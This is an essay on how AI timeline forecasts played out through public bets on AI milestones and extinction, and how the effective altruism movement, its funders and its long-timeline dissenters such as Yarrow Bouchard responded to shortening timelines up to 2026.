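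At that point he moved his AGI forecast by only a few years. He made a bigger change in December 2022, when he explained in *Updating my AI timelines* that his median for transformative AI had moved from about 2070 to about 2047. He defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year, or has a comparable effect. Using ChatGPT and similar models had convinced him that long chains of reasoning were a weaker barrier than he had thought. A forecasting model he had built gave 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition. He had also underestimated how much companies would spend on training, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years instead of twenty. Finally, he gave some weight to the fact that almost everyone else's timelines were getting shorter, even after allowing for a bandwagon effect.

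Matthew Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, nearly three years before the earlier deadline. He wrote in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. Anyone who extended the existing trends could have seen that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. Tamay Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023.

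They would have lost by the 2026 deadline anyway. In July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that a Google model had reached the olympiad milestone. OpenAI matched its score of 35 out of 42. A year later, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote got full marks, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. In retrospect, one LessWrong reader judged that all the benchmark and maths milestones had been met, but not those for the dishwashing robot and the reliable Tesla.

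Reaching a milestone did not always tell people much. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five olympiad problems the models solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. A gold medal had sounded like a great leap when the bet was written, but by the time models achieved it, people who followed the field already knew that AI could do nearly as well.

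### Was the fire alarm right?

In 2025 a reader wrote on LessWrong that the fire-alarm post had been right, that the pushback had been wrong, and that the people who disagreed had lost their bets. The forecast has held up well so far. It runs until April 2029, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters now think expert-level AI could well arrive before then. The critic who gave ten years of progress less than a 10% chance of producing AGI looks much too confident.

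The lost bets add little to this, since someone could expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI decades later, as Barnett did. When a commenter told him that losing so early should move him to AGI by 2029, he replied that it depended on the threshold. For AI that scores very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025. For AI that radically changes the human condition, it stayed at 2047, because regulation, war or other setbacks could delay that change even after impressive software existed.

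They also do not show that the movement should have raised the alarm. Another reader replied to the 2025 comment that the post had named no concrete action. That was a little harsh, because the post had proposed limits on computing power, but it had not explained how anyone would get them adopted.

Later forecasts also suggest that benchmarks are a poor way to tell the two sides apart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people's predictions for that year. Those who expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. Erdil and Lifland, for example, disagree mainly about how much a high score indicates about real work. The forecasters did worse on revenue, which bears more closely on real work. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic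 and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The bet still did some good because it made two sceptics write down exactly what they thought AI would fail to do, and Barnett then reviewed his mistakes publicly, milestone by milestone. The fire-alarm post listed no such milestones, so nobody could have held its author to the phrase "extremely dangerous" in the same way.

### Betting on larger events

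Some people have since tried to bet on something closer to the actual disagreement. Vasco Grilo, an EA Forum writer who mostly regards AI as a normal technology, has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* (2025) describes his bet of $2,000 against Manheim's $1,000 that US unemployment would not rise above 8% by around mid-2027. Manheim took the other side partly because of short timelines and partly because he expected the Trump administration's economic policy to go badly, so he could win for reasons unrelated to AI.

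Manheim also thought the odds were close to fair. A commenter objected that people learn more from a bet when both sides expect a clear profit, and that accepting roughly neutral odds just to make a bet loses this information. One remedy is for both sides to publish their probabilities, as Remmelt and Marcus do in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Remmelt gives himself about a 25% chance of winning, and Marcus gives him about 4%, mostly because one of the AI companies they chose might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil.

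Betting on AGI directly is harder because somebody has to define it. A comment under Grilo's *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* describes how the definition on Metaculus, a forecasting site, could favour either side. People with short timelines would win if a system that is clearly not AGI met all the listed conditions, while people with long timelines would keep their money if the question were too ambiguous to ever resolve.

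### Betting on doom

Human extinction is easier to define, but nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that it will happen. The economist Bryan Caplan worked around this in a 2017 bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky up front, and Yudkowsky must pay back more if the world is still there.

Grilo used the same method in 2024, when he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, at the request of its supporter Greg Colbourn. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo planned to send it to an animal welfare charity. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, while Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom.

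One reader of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* called the bet a sure loss for Colbourn, who must pay if he is wrong and will be dead if he is right. But Colbourn wanted the money early so that PauseAI could use it to prevent the catastrophe, and he wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. Critics replied that he could have borrowed the money instead. Repaying double after three years and eight months amounts to interest of about 21% a year, on top of inflation. Colbourn said banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income.

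Grilo's difficulty is making sure he gets paid. Colbourn had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable, so he relied mainly on his reputation to reassure Grilo. He could have deposited the repayment with a third party, but tying up €20,000 to direct €10,000 to PauseAI would have made less sense than donating his own money. The bet helps the pessimist only if he can spend the money he might owe, but if he spends it, he may be unable to repay the optimist.

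An EA Forum user, Bruce, later tried to make such promises easier to enforce with a legal template for a conditional gift. He gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion people were alive on each date. Colbourn has since made a smaller bet with Caplan. Caplan (2026) explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030.

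If everyone is still alive in January 2028, Grilo will have won the bet, but the result will be weak evidence about AI. Colbourn gave survival until then roughly a 50% chance, and Grilo thought it practically certain, so survival would favour Grilo's view by only about two to one. AGI could also have arrived by then without causing extinction.

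## How has effective altruism changed as timelines shortened?

In 2025, 80,000 Hours responded to shorter timelines by concentrating on AGI. The Centre for Effective Altruism kept its broad approach. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, is now spending much more on both AI and global health. Shorter timelines were one reason for these changes, along with the FTX scandal, new money and older arguments about future generations.

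### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

In March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that the organisation would put its effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Bowerman called AGI by 2030 "plausible", much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier, and thought there was a brief window to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed.

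80,000 Hours had ranked AI at the top of its list of pressing problems since 2016, but shorter timelines led it to cut back its work on other topics. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and would probably publish no new articles on other topics for the foreseeable future. Old articles would stay online with less promotion, and jobs outside AI would have to meet a higher standard to be listed. Its career advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, so the podcast and the website would have to change more than the advising. Bowerman admitted that other causes would become more neglected and called the decision a bet that might fail.

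One critic thought the movement's central organisations should not commit to a single cause when nobody can be sure which is best. The critic thought this despite working on AI full-time and mostly accepting longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority. In a survey of effective altruists, about 30% said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause, and for most respondents that cause was not existential risk. The critic also pointed out that AGI might arrive sooner without being more dangerous than people had thought.

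A new staff member replied that organisations should act on their beliefs when the evidence changes, but acknowledged that the shift might damage the community that 80,000 Hours recruits from. Other readers objected mainly to how the shift was announced. One summarised the announcement's tone as "AI risk is really bad and urgent let's go all in", and the employee who had reviewed the text agreed that it should have shown more awareness of the downsides. A newcomer to the movement wrote in *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that the decision might be justified, but was wary because the community had so little say in it.

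A reader called untanglerfish made the most practical suggestion. Since short timelines had motivated the shift, 80,000 Hours could promise to broaden its work again if AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. Bowerman had said only that the organisation would look for signs that its plan was going wrong. Forecast timelines have shortened since then, so such a promise would probably not have changed anything yet, but people working on other causes would have known what to expect.

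Another critic accused 80,000 Hours of "effectively saying the analysis is done" on how to do the most good. Arden Koehler, who works there, replied that organisations always need some intermediate goal. That is true, but an organisation that stops researching other causes is less likely to notice if it has chosen the wrong one.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism stays broad

Zachary Robinson became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2024, after a search in which its board was open to a change of direction. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, he committed CEA to promoting the question of how best to help others, and tools for answering it, instead of one fixed answer. He wrote that "EA is not AI safety", and that it is not longtermism or effective giving either. After 80,000 Hours announced its shift, Robinson's chief of staff replied on CEA's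 behalf that its principles-first approach had not changed.

Participation in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then rose by 20–25% in 2025 at every level of involvement, according to the Centre's *Building sustainable momentum*. The target had been 7.5–10%. These figures make it hard to argue that shorter timelines are shrinking the movement, but they count people who read the newsletter, attend events and so on, so they don't show which causes the newcomers care about.

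### MacAskill's third way

Will MacAskill supports the principles-first approach but worries that people use it as an excuse to keep their old causes. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025), a memo first written for a meeting of the movement's organisers, he rejects two attitudes he had met among its members.

Some people, many of them in AI safety, think effective altruism is a legacy movement and are content to let it fade. In the most favourable version of this view, effective altruism helped them see the importance of AI about ten years before everyone else, and now that they have found the key problem of their time, they can just work on it. Others want the movement to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

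MacAskill proposed that the movement keep its existing causes and take on the wider problems of a world with AGI. These include whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, what character companies should give them, and how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. He suggested that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on such new areas for now, rising to 30% or more. Hardly anyone was training people for this work, whereas AI safety had many fellowships. Some companies also paid new safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares. MacAskill found the movement "intellectually adrift" and thought the unanswered questions in these areas would attract good thinkers back to it.

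MacAskill's argument doesn't depend on very short timelines. He grants that the new work would pay off less if AI arrived within about three years, and his advice on student groups partly follows from this. If a typical member is 20 and needs three years to start contributing to AI safety, their work begins in 2028 at the earliest. That leaves a few years of useful work on his median timeline and almost none on shorter ones. AI safety groups were replacing effective altruism groups on many campuses, and he thought this was probably a mistake, at least in how far it had gone. He took seriously the reply that student interest in AI safety was booming and that groups should make use of it. Whether he is right depends on how much weight one gives to AI arriving early rather than late.

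### The replies to MacAskill

A commenter named Nick thought MacAskill had judged the movement too much by its ideas, since effective altruists were doing good on a large scale even when they had no new ones. Nick's examples included progress against factory farming and charities that had outgrown the movement's own donors. Another was GiveWell, which finds and funds cost-effective global health programmes and had raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Nick argued that such work takes a long time to build up, so encouraging experienced people to move to the next cause could waste much of what they had achieved.

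MacAskill agreed that these were real successes but answered that effective altruists ask whether they are doing the most good, not just a lot of it. He expects more change in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, and it would be surprising if the right priorities stayed the same throughout. His reply is persuasive about where newcomers should go but weaker on Nick's point about people with ten years of experience in another cause, because their skills and contacts may not transfer.

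Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, feared that some of the new problems were too hard to solve without pausing AI for decades. He worried that a movement whose members had built careers on proposed solutions might become overconfident in them and make a pause harder to achieve. MacAskill also favours slowing AI down, but thinks short delays bring most of the benefit. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the time available, extending that time from six months to a year is worth as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is much easier to arrange.

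Wei Dai answered that this may be wrong if people have to solve several problems to get a good outcome. As an example, he gave the formula 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) for the chance of solving one problem with a pause of x years. That chance is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and about 88% after twenty, so the second decade helps half as much as the first. But the chance of solving four such problems, if they are independent, goes from 6% to 32% to 59%, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first. The numbers are invented, but they show that the two men's disagreement depends largely on how many of these problems the world can fail to solve and still get a good outcome.

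Another commenter, who studies how people might gradually lose power to AI, worried about who would join these fields. Effective altruists tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and to think in terms of individuals. The commenter thought this approach poorly suited questions about culture and institutions, and would not choose to double the number of people in the fields if all the newcomers leaned that way.

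### Spending by cause

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history and more than 50% above 2024, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). The table combines figures from three other Coefficient Giving publications: *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) and *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

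| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, AI security and training people for the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by about September |
| People's health and wellbeing, and farm animals | No comparable figure | Over $400 million | $1 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations alone |

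Spending on the listed areas doesn't add up to the 2025 total, so these figures probably leave out some grants. Even so, AI spending grew faster than the budget as a whole and made up about a third of it in 2025.

The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gives shorter timelines, both their own and those of many experts, as the first reason for the increase. Grantmakers also work faster now. They approved $10 million for a mathematician's AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation. One team plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other teams hedge across different dates.

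More surprisingly, shorter timelines were also a reason to spend more on global health. Coefficient Giving had promised $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 and raised this to $1 billion in July, mainly because it expected many more donations to global health in future years. Those donations would make good opportunities harder to find, so it wanted to fund more of them now and help charities grow. AI was a secondary reason. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid, so a fixed sum for global health would do more good if donors spent it before that happens. To spend this much, Coefficient Giving halved its standard for cost-effectiveness, and it now funds health work that saves a year of healthy life for $100. It describes the increase as a one-off.

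Some of this growth would probably have happened even if nobody had changed their forecast. Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy, and MacAskill expects hundreds of people whose wealth depends on AI to give billions of dollars. Rapid AI progress both shortened timelines and made potential donors richer, and the spending figures alone don't show how much each effect contributed.

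### Who can speak for the movement?

In a 2025 EA Forum discussion, one user argued that the movement's expectations of its representatives had changed. Ten years earlier, the user wrote, someone could lead a student group, work for an organisation that supports the movement or speak for it in public while giving AGI little thought because global poverty seemed much more important. They could also say they cared only about people alive now or born within the next century. The user implied that such a person would no longer be acceptable.

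Another user replied that expert opinion had changed too. When most experts thought powerful AI was far away, people working on poverty had little reason to consider it. Someone might still reasonably ignore AGI today, for instance because they doubt anyone can influence how it goes, but they would have to think about it more than before. The second user thought it was still common in the movement to care only about people living now or fairly soon.

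The first user insisted that the change was mainly social, arguing that AGI by 2030 had been more plausible in 2015, when it was 15 years away, than in 2025, when it was less than five years away. A third user pointed out that the fair comparison is between how plausible AGI within five years looked in 2015 and how plausible it looked in 2025. On that comparison, the evidence had become much stronger, and it has become stronger again since. Social pressure could still affect what people say, but a change in the movement's expectations is not enough to show that it does.

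Nobody in the exchange named a person who had lost a role over this. The public speakers in 2026 included Robinson, who emphasised global health to reporters, and the head of Giving What We Can, but that doesn't show whether either could have ignored AGI altogether. Both sides of the discussion support the more modest claim that a lack of interest in AGI now needs a defence.

An earlier EA Forum post described a growing "schism" between AI safety and the rest of the movement. Its author had joined effective altruism in about 2019 and at first ruled out a career in AI safety because they were nontechnical, but later took an operations job in the field. The author thought AI would probably transform the world within 20 years, either by killing everyone or by helping to solve the problems that other effective altruists were working on. Most people outside AI safety seemed to expect their lives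 to look much the same in 20 years, so the two groups appeared to be planning for different futures.

One reader objected that "schism" was the wrong word for a disagreement about the future, and that using it might help cause a real split. The author conceded that they had overgeneralised. The post is one person's impression, but the difficulty it describes is real. The next section covers how people who expect AI later experience the disagreement.

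### Other causes of the change

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the movement's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT came out. Any comparison of the movement before and after that month therefore includes the effects of both events. The Centre for Effective Altruism attributes the loss of momentum in the following years to FTX, and one applicant told its staff that she had been reluctant to put effective altruism on her CV. MacAskill thinks the scandal also gave the movement's leaders a "PR mentality", in which they asked what was good for the brand before asking what was true. A former student organiser replied to his memo that members still had no formal way to hold anyone accountable, citing examples that included Mechanize, the automation company that Barnett and Besiroglu helped to found.

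The funding data are harder to interpret. One commenter on *Historical EA funding data* thought the apparent fall in grants since 2022 came entirely from global health, while funding for other causes was stable or growing. But another suggested adding $155 million to GiveWell's figure, enough to change many of the conclusions. The data are therefore weak evidence that AI took money away from global health.

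Longtermism had drawn people away from the movement's original causes well before timelines became this short. A feature in 34th Street (2026), a University of Pennsylvania student magazine, quotes Berkey, an early member who ended up far from the movement's centre, as saying that longtermists can come to see global poverty as "a rounding error" next to human extinction. Longtermists had identified pandemics as a major threat by 2014.

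Shorter timelines have since made the case for working on AI less dependent on longtermism. In the replies to 80,000 Hours, Greg Colbourn, who made the bets on human extinction, argued that people don't need to care about distant generations to want to avoid being killed in the near future. Another reader agreed, but said this did not settle whether an extra donation would do more good in AI safety than against malaria or factory farming. That comparison is much closer when future generations aren't counted.

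AI safety was also becoming a separate field. In June 2022, before ChatGPT and the FTX collapse, Claire Zabel, who now leads Coefficient Giving's short-timelines team, advised recruiters to talk more about existential risk and less about effective altruism and longtermism. MacAskill thinks this may have been good advice then, but that the movement has since gone too far in that direction. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, describes a field with its own training programmes, which many people join because they care about AI, with no particular interest in effective altruism. When an AI safety group replaces an effective altruism group on a campus, what looks like the movement's decline may partly be the growth of a field it helped to start.

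### How outsiders see the movement in 2026

Outsiders now often associate effective altruism with AI before anything else. In September 2026, after several prominent people in AI called for slower development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described organisations linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the White House accused effective altruists in a memo of preferring to save "shrimp over families".

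These attacks may be aimed more at preventing regulation than at the movement itself. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes them as a way to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it leads to laws. If so, they don't seem to have worked yet, since 63% of Americans in a recent poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

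Other critics think effective altruists are too friendly to AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants humanists to take the lead instead. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist who works at the company. The donations the movement hopes for will also depend partly on how much AI companies are worth.

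Many effective altruists work on neither AI nor its regulation. Olvera lists programmes against malaria, lead poisoning and suicide by pesticide, and credits GiveWell with saving about 340,000 lives. She also says that people who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity are a loud minority, even within AI safety. This is her impression from the people she knows, and she cites no survey.

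Robinson told reporters in November that equating effective altruism with AI safety was false, and that global health had received "much more money than AI" for many years. The funding claim was true in 2024, when GiveWell's donors other than Coefficient Giving gave nearly twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI. By 2025 the gap was small. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants that year, compared with Coefficient Giving's $351 million for AI. Both figures could reach about $1 billion in 2026. These figures leave out smaller funders on each side, but at this scale global health no longer has a clear lead.

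## What is it like to expect AI later than those around you?

Some effective altruists who expect AGI to be decades away say they no longer feel at home in the movement, and some who expect it soon feel that everyone else is ignoring it. Most of the testimony comes from a few people on the EA Forum. Surveys show that a minority of members are unhappy about the attention AI gets, but the surveys haven't measured whether people with long timelines are more likely to leave.

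### Yarrow Bouchard's account

The fullest account comes from Yarrow Bouchard, who was following effective altruism before it had a name. She joined Giving What We Can's Facebook group when it had a few hundred members, and later helped run a student group. In April 2025 the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda wrote on the Forum that he still identified as an effective altruist. Bouchard replied at length in the same thread, *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* (Nanda, 2025), that she no longer felt an affinity with the movement. She wrote that it had "gone from tuberculosis to transhumanism" and that she hadn't signed up for that.

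Bouchard objects to the belief that AGI is only a few years away, not to the idea of AGI itself. She has been interested in AGI for at least as long as in effective altruism, and the first post on her 2015 blog was about how important it would be. When she read Anthropic leaders' predictions of AGI within two years, it felt less like a debate than like meeting someone in a manic or psychotic state, whom it might be unkind to argue with.

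Part of Bouchard's complaint is that the movement's focus has shifted towards AI. In the student group she remembers from 2015 to 2017, global poverty was the main focus, followed by animal welfare, and AI was marginal. Three days after her first comment, she wrote in her 2023 thread, *Yarrow's Quick takes*, that she still cared about choosing cost-effective charities but no longer had a community she wanted to discuss them with. David Mathers, who was in Oxford when the movement began there, agreed that its leaders had become more focused on AI, but he wasn't sure that effective altruists were spending less on poverty and animals than in 2015 or 2018. Although it doesn't address Bouchard's lack of a community, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to global health in 2026 supports his doubt.

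Another user thought the largest donors had changed their priorities more than ordinary members had. The Forum's donation election, in which users vote on how to divide a sum between charities, offers some support for this view. JWS, a Forum user, concluded from the results that the voters valued animal welfare much more than the major funders did.

Bouchard also accused effective altruists of being selective about experts. She wrote that they believed people who predicted AGI soon but dismissed the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, surveys of AI researchers, and superforecasters without giving a principled reason. She suspected that many had simply picked up their intuitions from one another. Months later, a user named Linch answered a similar charge by saying that effective altruists take AGI seriously because the best available evidence supports doing so, but whether the evidence supports it is the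 point in dispute. A better reply comes from Todd's later comparison of past forecasts, in which superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did.

Bouchard's most personal complaint is about hostility. She wrote that people who dissent on AGI meet with an impulse "to degrade or humiliate" them more than with curiosity. She gave no examples in that comment, so readers can't judge how often this happened or how bad it was. The replies to her follow-up were friendly. Jeroen Willems, who thinks the shift towards AI is justified, told her that her voice was important and that he hoped she would stay. People may well have treated her badly, but the contempt in these arguments comes from both sides. In December 2025, Bouchard herself compared LessWrong's influence on the movement to that of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory.

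Finally, she distrusts the movement's claim to welcome criticism. She thinks members make a token effort to invite it, feel open-minded as a result, and become more confident in what they already believed. She also thinks they listen to people who suggest small changes but ignore people who think the whole approach is wrong.

The reception of Bouchard's own posts is mixed evidence for this. She published 20 on the Forum between late October 2025 and early October 2026, most of them about AI, and 19 had positive scores from readers' votes. One of those 19 criticised the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report, whose wording the Institute later corrected. The exception, *EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0* (2026), proposed separate names for the movement's poverty-focused and AI-focused halves. Bouchard rightly noted that when critics attack the evidence for imminent superintelligence, defenders often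 point to GiveWell's careful research, which is about something else. But the post also claimed that a cult had taken over the movement and that the Forum suppressed dissent, and commenters mostly argued about her evidence and tone.

JWS describes a less personal way the Forum may discourage criticism. After the FTX scandal, the Forum began to give less prominence to posts about the community itself. Many users were exhausted and welcomed the change. But criticism of the movement often counts as a post about the community, so JWS thinks fewer people now see it.

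### Bouchard's forecast

In the same April comment, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 1 January 2030 at "significantly less than 0.1%". She thought it less likely than Jill Stein winning the 2028 presidential election for the Green Party. One of her reasons was that Apple had delayed an improved version of Siri until 2027, and she could not believe that AGI would arrive before Apple had finished the upgrade. But Apple's delay is weak evidence about what the leading AI developers can build.

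Few other sceptics are nearly as confident as Bouchard. Erdil gave a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a kind of evidence Bouchard accused others of dismissing, respondents gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is at least a hundred times her figure, even though the threshold is demanding and the date is earlier.

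Her estimate looks even harder to defend in late 2026, when the AI Futures Project's forecasters think expert-level AI could well arrive before 2028. They may be much too confident. But by putting the probability below one in a thousand, she treats the gap between clean and messy work as a settled question, when even Wiblin, who finds the evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first looks, considers it unresolved.

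Later events have also counted against Bouchard's view of the AI business. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (Bouchard, 2025), she wrote that generative AI could do little of practical or financial value for business customers. By the following July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year. There could still be a bubble, since investors can overpay for shares in a company whose products are useful. She hoped a crash would make effective altruists rethink AGI as deeply as they had rethought other things after FTX collapsed. A crash would be some evidence against short timelines, but a technology can keep spreading after one, as the internet did after the dotcom crash.

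In June 2026 Bouchard was still offering to bet against AGI within five to ten years, with the loser giving about $20 to the winner's chosen charity. One user was willing to bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would reach $200 billion by June 2027, an outcome they thought 60–70% likely. In late July the two were still working out the terms. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, that will fit Bouchard's forecast, but it also won't surprise anyone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then.

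### Doubting the date but backing the work

Bouchard would like the movement to return to working on poverty and animal welfare, but other people who doubt that AGI is imminent want it to keep working on AI. Replying to the essay about the bubble, a user called Mjreard agreed that effective altruists overestimate how soon AGI will come and will lose some credibility for it. But Mjreard thought a 10% chance of AGI this decade was enough to justify their work on AI, because the movement was small and nobody else was doing the work effectively. Mjreard wished people in AI safety were still as comfortable stressing their uncertainty as they had been before ChatGPT.

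Mathers also saw a divide between people who are convinced that AGI is near and people who support AI safety because it has a small chance of doing a very large amount of good. He placed the movement's Oxford founders closer to the second group. As late as 2022, MacAskill wrote that AGI might be more than 50 years away. People in the second group can lengthen their timelines a good deal without changing what they work on.

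A user called Arepo doubted that a 10% chance settles the matter. On some pessimistic estimates, the risk of other catastrophes is 1–2% a year, or 10–18% over a decade. If a collapse of civilisation would be about half as bad as extinction, those dangers could deserve some of the money now going to AI. Arepo also worried that some proposals made in the name of AI safety, such as racing China, would increase the danger. Another user added that if AGI isn't close, a pause could block AI that would have helped medical researchers without doing great harm.

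People with long timelines can still be influential in effective altruism. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and he remains one of the movement's most respected thinkers, though Bouchard was surprised by how little attention his essay on the limits of scaling up AI training received.

Working on AI safety doesn't guarantee a sense of belonging. In late 2024 JWS, a Forum user who was sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk, hoped that a sceptical voice would be useful there. They later announced that they were leaving the movement's online spaces one by one. Their reasons included philosophical disagreements and having no close friends in the movement. By the time of the announcement they were more involved in AI safety professionally than before, but their views were unusual in that field too.

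### Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil drew a different conclusion from their long timelines. In April 2025 they left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training and testing AI systems. Its stated goal was the full automation of the economy. Barnett said they were betting that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work broadly, rather than from what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. This fits Erdil's case for a slow transition, in which AI has to learn many kinds of messy work. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* reports that Besiroglu estimated the market at more than $60 trillion a year by adding up the world's wages. The company would start with office jobs.

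The reaction was hostile enough for Fortune to cover it in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, said he had huge respect for the founders' work at Epoch but was "sad to see this". On the EA Forum, some people felt betrayed because Epoch had raised money and recruited staff there, and had received part of its funding from donors worried about AI. One campaigner for a pause in AI development called Barnett a "sellout and traitor".

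Barnett replied that he still considered himself an effective altruist. He wrote that Mechanize had received none of the philanthropic money and would make no substantial use of what he had produced with it. The label "traitor" is hard to justify in his case, since he had argued publicly against slowing AI down for more than two years. Several users who disliked the company made the same point. One user asked whether Epoch should return unspent donations if its views had changed since it raised them. Another wondered whether 80,000 Hours would then owe refunds for its turn towards AGI.

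The argument was mainly about speeding AI up, and nobody called Barnett a traitor for expecting AGI late. He complained that support for slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value in the movement. The dispute may still disadvantage other people with long timelines. One critic feared that funders would hesitate to support forecasters with unusual views, in case those forecasters later used what they had learned to accelerate AI. Some users concluded that organisations should hire people who share their values. Another user asked how an organisation could forecast AGI well if it hired only people committed to short timelines.

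### Living with short timelines

People who expect AGI soon can also feel alone. The forum post about a "schism" came from someone in their twenties who was reconsidering whether to save for retirement. When a colleague remarked how strange it would be for today's babies to have their whole lives recorded online, the writer thought that other changes could be much stranger, if they were all still alive. The writer had also come to distrust any picture of the future that left out AGI, including the plans of most effective altruists working on other causes.

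The Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast episode *AI Timelines and Human Psychology (with Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse)* discusses the feeling of living in a "fast world" or a "slow world" and the difficulty of committing to long projects. Hastings-Woodhouse finds the case for short timelines somewhat more convincing, but calls herself extremely uncertain because people who have thought about the question longer disagree so radically. Many people who take short timelines seriously are probably in her position and have to plan for both worlds.

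Others accept the urgency but don't know how to act on it. One Forum user asked what advice on acting under short timelines meant for people who didn't work at AI companies and didn't expect to soon. The same user warned against giving up on long plans too quickly, since a 25% chance of AGI by 2040 reduces the value of a fifteen-year plan by only about a quarter. The same reasoning applies to pensions, since forgoing some spending unnecessarily is a smaller loss than being poor in old age because you didn't save.

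Some people with short timelines also leave. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay reposted on the Forum, describes people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The essay calls this a "tidal wave". MacAskill rejected the same attitude in his memo. Unlike Bouchard, who felt left behind, these people feel that they have outgrown the movement.

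### What the surveys found

Forum posts can show that people have an experience and what it is like, but not how common it is. People with strong feelings are more likely to write, and those who drift away quietly leave no posts. People who do explain why they left also tend to have several reasons. Bouchard put AGI first on a list of ten, which also included sexual harassment, racism, jargon and the influence of LessWrong, so even she can't tell us whether she would have stayed if AI had been the only problem.

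Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly surveys the movement, has the most direct figures. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, surveyed 398 people in December 2023 and early January 2024. They invited everyone to give reasons for being dissatisfied with the community, and 304 did.

| Reason for dissatisfaction | Share of the 304 who called it very important |
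|---|---|
| How the movement chooses between causes | 22% |
| Leadership | 20% |
| Diversity, inclusion, and racism or sexism | 19% |
| Scandals | 18% |
| Too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism | 16% |

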